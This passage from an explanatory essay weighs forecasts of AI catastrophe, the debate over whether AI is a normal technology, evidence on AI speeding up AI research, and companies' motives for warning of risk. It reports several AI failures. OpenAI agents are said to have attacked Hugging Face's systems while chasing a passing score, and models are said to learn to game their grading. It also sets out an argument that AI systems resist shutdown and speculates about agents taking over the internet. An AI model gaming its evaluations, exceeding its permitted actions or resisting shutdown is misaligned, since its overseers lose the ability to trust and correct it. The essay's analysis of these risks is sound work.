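1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

But one event could belong to several categories. For example, an AI-designed virus could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the overall probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

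For nearly all the risks, the experts gave the most responsibility for dealing with them to companies that develop general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable but gave them much less responsibility. One expert compared AI to social media, where individuals choose to share false information but the platforms are the best place to intervene. On this view, developers are responsible for preventing misuse even if their intentions are good, because they have the most power to prevent it.

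### Why other forecasts are so much lower

Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. In those tournaments, a catastrophe meant the death of a tenth of humanity, or around 800 million people. The Delphi threshold was about a million deaths, and a disaster could also reach it without killing anyone. The Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks is between 60 and 2,100 times higher than the tournament figures. The estimates could still all be roughly right, because smaller disasters are so much more common than larger ones.

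The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey that used the higher threshold. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about major dangers. The experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 10% by 2100, so they attributed about half of the danger to AI.

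The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. On 10 September, the median forecast was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models' forecasts differed, with Claude Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra 7.5%.

In July an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, so these answers deserve some weight, but they are not an independent check on the human estimates. Each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), and those sources may include published forecasts by human experts. Models also learn from text in which people argue about AI and extinction.

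| Event | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker causes an epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% a year, or 1.0% with strong AI help | Righetti |
| Humans cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 21% by 2030, or 12% with precautions | Saeri and colleagues |
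| AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of people (experts) | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of people (AI models) | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The last two rows cover the outcomes closest to the end of civilisation, but they include disasters in which AI acts against everyone's wishes. The chance of misuse killing a tenth of humanity must therefore be lower than these totals, though the experts did not say by how much. But the totals might leave out a permanent tyranny, which might kill far fewer people.

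### Two older surveys

People still quote two older sets of figures, which are now mainly of historical interest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions and tried to persuade one another. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction through disease by 2100 was 1.01% among specialists in biological risk and 0.012% among superforecasters. The specialists' figure was more than 80 times higher, but only seven of them completed the final survey.

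The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the participants could not account for later advances in AI. Many also doubted that biological weapons would be useful to anyone.

The other set of estimates comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, some of whom estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power for humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives their median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The question combined misuse with loss of control and set no deadline, and AI has changed a great deal since the researchers answered it.

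### Who gets asked

Kestin and Soares also asked a different group nearly the same question and got very different answers. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The audience's median answer was between 40% and 60% before the talk, and between 60% and 80% about an hour later.

The audience was not representative of any wider group. People had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with that title, and only 89 of about 180 completed both surveys. They also had to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which the researchers in 2023 did not have to do. After the talk, 60% of those who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Many people in the audience probably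 had no firm estimate to begin with, since an hour's discussion changed so many answers.

Expert panels have a milder version of the same problem. People who believe that a catastrophe is likely have more reason to study it, and organisers tend to look for experts where those people work. Williams says that the 2022 tournament recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk, and that its biological specialists were probably more worried than their profession as a whole. Surveys of AI researchers could instead be too reassuring, because people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid a career in building it.

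Superforecasters are less open to this objection, because organisers choose them for their accuracy on other subjects. But they earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within a year or so. Nobody knows whether the same skill works for events decades away, in a field where most of them have no training.

### Predicting something that has never happened

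No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic. Suppose such an attack has been possible for 50 years. If the yearly chance of such an epidemic had been 5%, the probability of seeing none in that time would have been only about 8%, so a risk that high is unlikely. But the probability would have been 61% with a yearly chance of 1%, and 93% with 0.15%. The record is therefore weak evidence about which of Righetti's two figures is closer to the truth, and it predates capable AI.

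The participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about how to use such a record. For natural disease, they had centuries of epidemics to draw on. Teams most often put the historical rate of epidemics that killed more than 1% of humanity within five years at a little over 0.3% a year, but they disagreed about which centuries to count, and most forecasters seem to have thought the risk had fallen since. For biological weapons, some wanted to count only successful attacks, which gave a starting rate of zero for large-scale attacks by terrorists. Others wanted to include failed attempts, or cases in which someone without a biological weapon would probably have used one if they could.

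Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong, but they can rarely do this with forecasts of catastrophe. If one expert gives a catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and another gives it 3%, it most likely won't happen, and both will seem to have been right.

Some predictions about AI's abilities have already proved wrong, either underestimating what AI knew or overestimating what beginners could do with it. Most participants in the 2025 survey expected AI to need until after 2030 to match top virologists on the written test, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025, within months of their answers. Most of the specialists and forecasters who tried to predict the laboratory trial were surprised by how little AI helped the novices. Abilities are also the easiest part of the calculation to test, since researchers can run another trial but cannot run an experiment to find out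 how many people would release a plague if they could.

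## Why do informed people still disagree?

People who know the evidence about AI well still reach opposite conclusions, mainly because they expect different things to happen in the next few years. Some of their disagreements are about facts that will become clearer with time. Others are about values, or about how governments should act before anyone knows who is right.

### Is AI a normal technology?

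Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of the model, and they expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. They call AI a "normal technology" in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, meaning that people should not treat it as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. They don't mean that it is minor, and Narayanan compares it to the industrial revolution.

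Their main reason is that a powerful technology has to pass through three stages. In an example from the legal review site Jotwell, building a new language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because people have to change how they work. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* made a similar point in November 2026. OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 377 open mathematical questions, but the writer's bank still had no chatbot that could reliably sort out a problem with a transfer.

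In July 2026, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* added that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI still. In September, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI was doing, Narayanan said he did not think this was close. He pointed out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects the same in other jobs, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work in between that is hard to specify.

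The best evidence against him appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

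Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, also doubts that METR's findings show what Cotra fears. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make more of it, from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its own successor. Recursion was weak when smiths used iron tools to make better iron, and when railways carried the materials for more railways. Ball thinks METR found weak recursion on a large scale and almost no evidence of the strong kind.

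For the blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the question is whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Suppose each advance makes research *k* times as fast, but the next advance takes *h* times as much work. If the first advance takes *T* months, the second takes *T* × *h*/*k*, the third takes *T* × (*h*/*k*)², and so on. When *h* is smaller than *k*, the times shrink, and their total never exceeds

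*T* / (1 − *h*/*k*).

With *T* = 12, *k* = 2 and *h* = 1.5, the first three advances take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and any number of advances would fit into 48 months. In reality, a shortage of chips or some other limit would end the run, but AI might have changed enormously by then. With *h* = 3, the advances take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows. Nobody has measured *h* and *k* well enough to know which case applies. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, while several economists and technologists whom Smith cites argue that each advance takes more resources than the last.

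Slow diffusion is more reassuring about jobs than about misuse. A thief can use a new model as soon as he opens an account, without having to persuade lawyers, staff and customers as a bank does. Slow diffusion also hampers defence, since many hospitals and small firms are slow to install software fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor propose to address catastrophic risks through resilience, the ability of societies to withstand attacks and recover from them, but the measures that build resilience also have to spread through society.

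This dispute is mostly about facts, and another year or two of measurements should narrow it, but governments have to act before then. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, while people who expect an intelligence explosion fear that waiting for proof would leave no time to respond. The two sides are closer on one policy, as Narayanan, Ball and OpenAI all think people should stay in control of how AI develops its successors.

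### Is misuse or loss of control the main danger?

In a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, the philosopher Michael Huemer doubts that machines will rebel but fears that people will misuse them. When a Quinnipiac poll made Americans choose, slightly more than half also picked human use as the bigger worry. One advantage of this view is that it assumes nothing about what machines might want. Plenty of people already want money, power or revenge, and Anthropic has recorded some of them using AI to get it.

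Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, is most concerned about AI takeover. In November 2026, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of it within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

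Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the longer argument behind this fear:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more resources. Systems with very different goals may therefore all resist being switched off, an idea that philosophers call instrumental convergence.
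3. If such a system could also improve itself far beyond human ability, people might be unable to stop it.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the start of this argument on a small scale, since OpenAI's agents pursued a passing score instead of what OpenAI wanted. It gives much less support to the last step, because Hugging Face's security team stopped the agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a guess about future models, and even that much damage would be far from the end of civilisation.

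Misuse and unintended harm can both be real dangers. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an introductory page on LessWrong, points out that an arsonist can burn down a village and that a fire nobody meant to spread can burn down a city. Misuse can also lead to unintended harm, if a criminal loses control of AI agents.

Which danger someone ranks first can depend on values as well as predictions. Suppose misuse has a 10% chance of killing a million people and loss of control has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion. The expected deaths are

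0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 from misuse, and

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 from loss of control.

Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths would deal with loss of control first, while someone who wants to prevent the most likely disaster would start with misuse, particularly if they distrusted the 0.1%. These invented figures show that two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about which danger is the main one.

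How people rank the two dangers matters most when a measure against one makes the other worse. Training models to obey reliably makes an AI rebellion less likely, but it could also give a would-be dictator a more dependable tool, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue. Other measures, such as closely monitoring what agents do, help with both dangers, so anyone unsure about the ranking has a good reason to begin with those.

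### Does talk of catastrophe do harm of its own?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, thinks it matters that AI applications are not meant to harm people. He made his case in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, in The Batch, around Halloween 2023. Some high school students had said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause human extinction and did not want to be part of that. Ng fears that such talk scares young people away from careers that would suit them and benefit society. He also accuses lobbyists for some large companies of using the fear to promote licences for large AI models, which would hold back open-source competitors.

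His evidence about careers is thin. The students were taking courses designed by a company his firm had invested in, and he does not say how many of them felt this way or chose a different career. He also assumes the fear is exaggerated. If AI might really kill everyone, a student who avoids the field is reasonable, though the field may lose someone who would have made AI safer.

Ng's objection that the arguments are vague is stronger. When he asked people worried about extinction how it would happen, he found that their arguments came down to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove. Since then, researchers such as Righetti have estimated each step of a biological attack separately, so people can dispute individual numbers. Accounts of how misuse could lead to extinction are still much less specific.

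Other critics say that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, such as biased software and invasions of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues break this argument into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly brings more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and makes companies and politicians focus on the future. The critics argue that these effects then draw attention away from present harms.

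They find little support for the causal links. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. More money could pay for work on both present and future harms. One member of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning.

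Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are more critical of the warnings. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers about AI escaping human control and found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that discussed the power of large technology companies. They conclude that such speculation gets in the way of regulating the harm AI does today. But they searched for papers in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026 gave researchers real cases to study. A review of academic papers also cannot show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. And because the papers were about loss of control, the criticism applies less to warnings about misuse.

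Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. They registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to select convenient results afterwards. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were also much more concerned about immediate harms to begin with, which fits the ABC poll.

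This is strong evidence that reading about catastrophe does not distract people from present harms. It is weaker evidence about parliaments and research funders, which have limited time and money and may have to choose between the two. In 2025, though, California passed both SB 53, on catastrophic risks, and a separate law on companion chatbots.

So the factual part of the charge looks weak where researchers have tested it. The remaining question is one of values: how to divide limited resources between people whom AI harms now and a much larger number whom it might harm later. The LessWrong page quotes Yoshua Bengio's comparison with climate change, in which he asks whether we should ignore future rises in sea level because there are already droughts. He means that we should not have to choose, but a government with a fixed budget still has to decide how much to spend on each.

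### What AI companies gain from their warnings

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes China.

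The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

Some critics thought Amodei's warnings were marketing. Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department called "existential risk". On this view, each warning also advertises the product, because only a very powerful product could be so dangerous.

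Critics also accuse large companies of wanting rules that would hurt their smaller rivals. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that established companies can afford audits and evaluators, while new ones might not survive them. It also questions METR's independence. One of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela.

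Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he says, but points out that, with Anthropic about to sell shares on the stock market, he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also expects evaluators who have desks at Anthropic but earn much less than its staff to end up applying for jobs there. He argues that supervisors inside banks can do their work only because the government requires banks to accept them.

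Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds an argument about timing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay. It filed its public prospectus on 26 October, released new models on 9 November and went public on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

The pattern is less suspicious than it looks, because Anthropic was so busy that autumn. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 69 were within 11 days of at least one of those four events, so an essay published on a random day in that period would have had about an 86% chance of falling that close to one.

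### What the warnings cost them

A company's warning is more believable if the company has made sacrifices that an insincere one would not make. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead over competitors for the sake of its mission. For example, it held back its Mythos model from February to June. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that Anthropic postponed training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It did so in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

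Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date. But even its sceptical author believes there was some delay, because the company had already mentioned it in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors did not seem to mind. The shares rose by about 7% on the day the essay came out, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

The delay may also achieve little, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead.

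Warnings can also create legal costs. California's attorney general has used OpenAI's warnings against it over the Hugging Face attack. A company that cared only about its profits might prefer not to leave such a record.

Anthropic's lobbying is mixed evidence about its motives. In his second essay, Amodei proposed letting a government agency block dangerous models, and making leading companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. But in October Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under that bill, the government could stop a model only by convincing a judge of an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would revise that part. The draft suggests that the essays are not a full account of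 what Anthropic wants, but it also counts against the theory that the company is seeking heavy rules to crush its rivals, because its rules were light.

In one case, outsiders were more alarmed than the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI speeding up research. Anthropic could have announced this itself if it had simply wanted to frighten people.

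The dispute over trust is partly about companies' motives, which outsiders cannot observe. A company can believe its warnings and also profit from them. But a warning can be true whatever the motive behind it, and people can sometimes check it without trusting the company. For example, Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems before OpenAI acknowledged its role, and Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the weaknesses in cryptography were real.

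Warnings that nobody outside the companies can check are harder to deal with. One sensible response is to prefer rules that would work even if the companies were insincere, such as inspections by people the companies neither choose nor pay. Karpf and Amodei disagree less about this than their quarrel suggests. Karpf wants the government to enforce oversight, and Amodei has called on governments to require evaluators at every leading company. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution".
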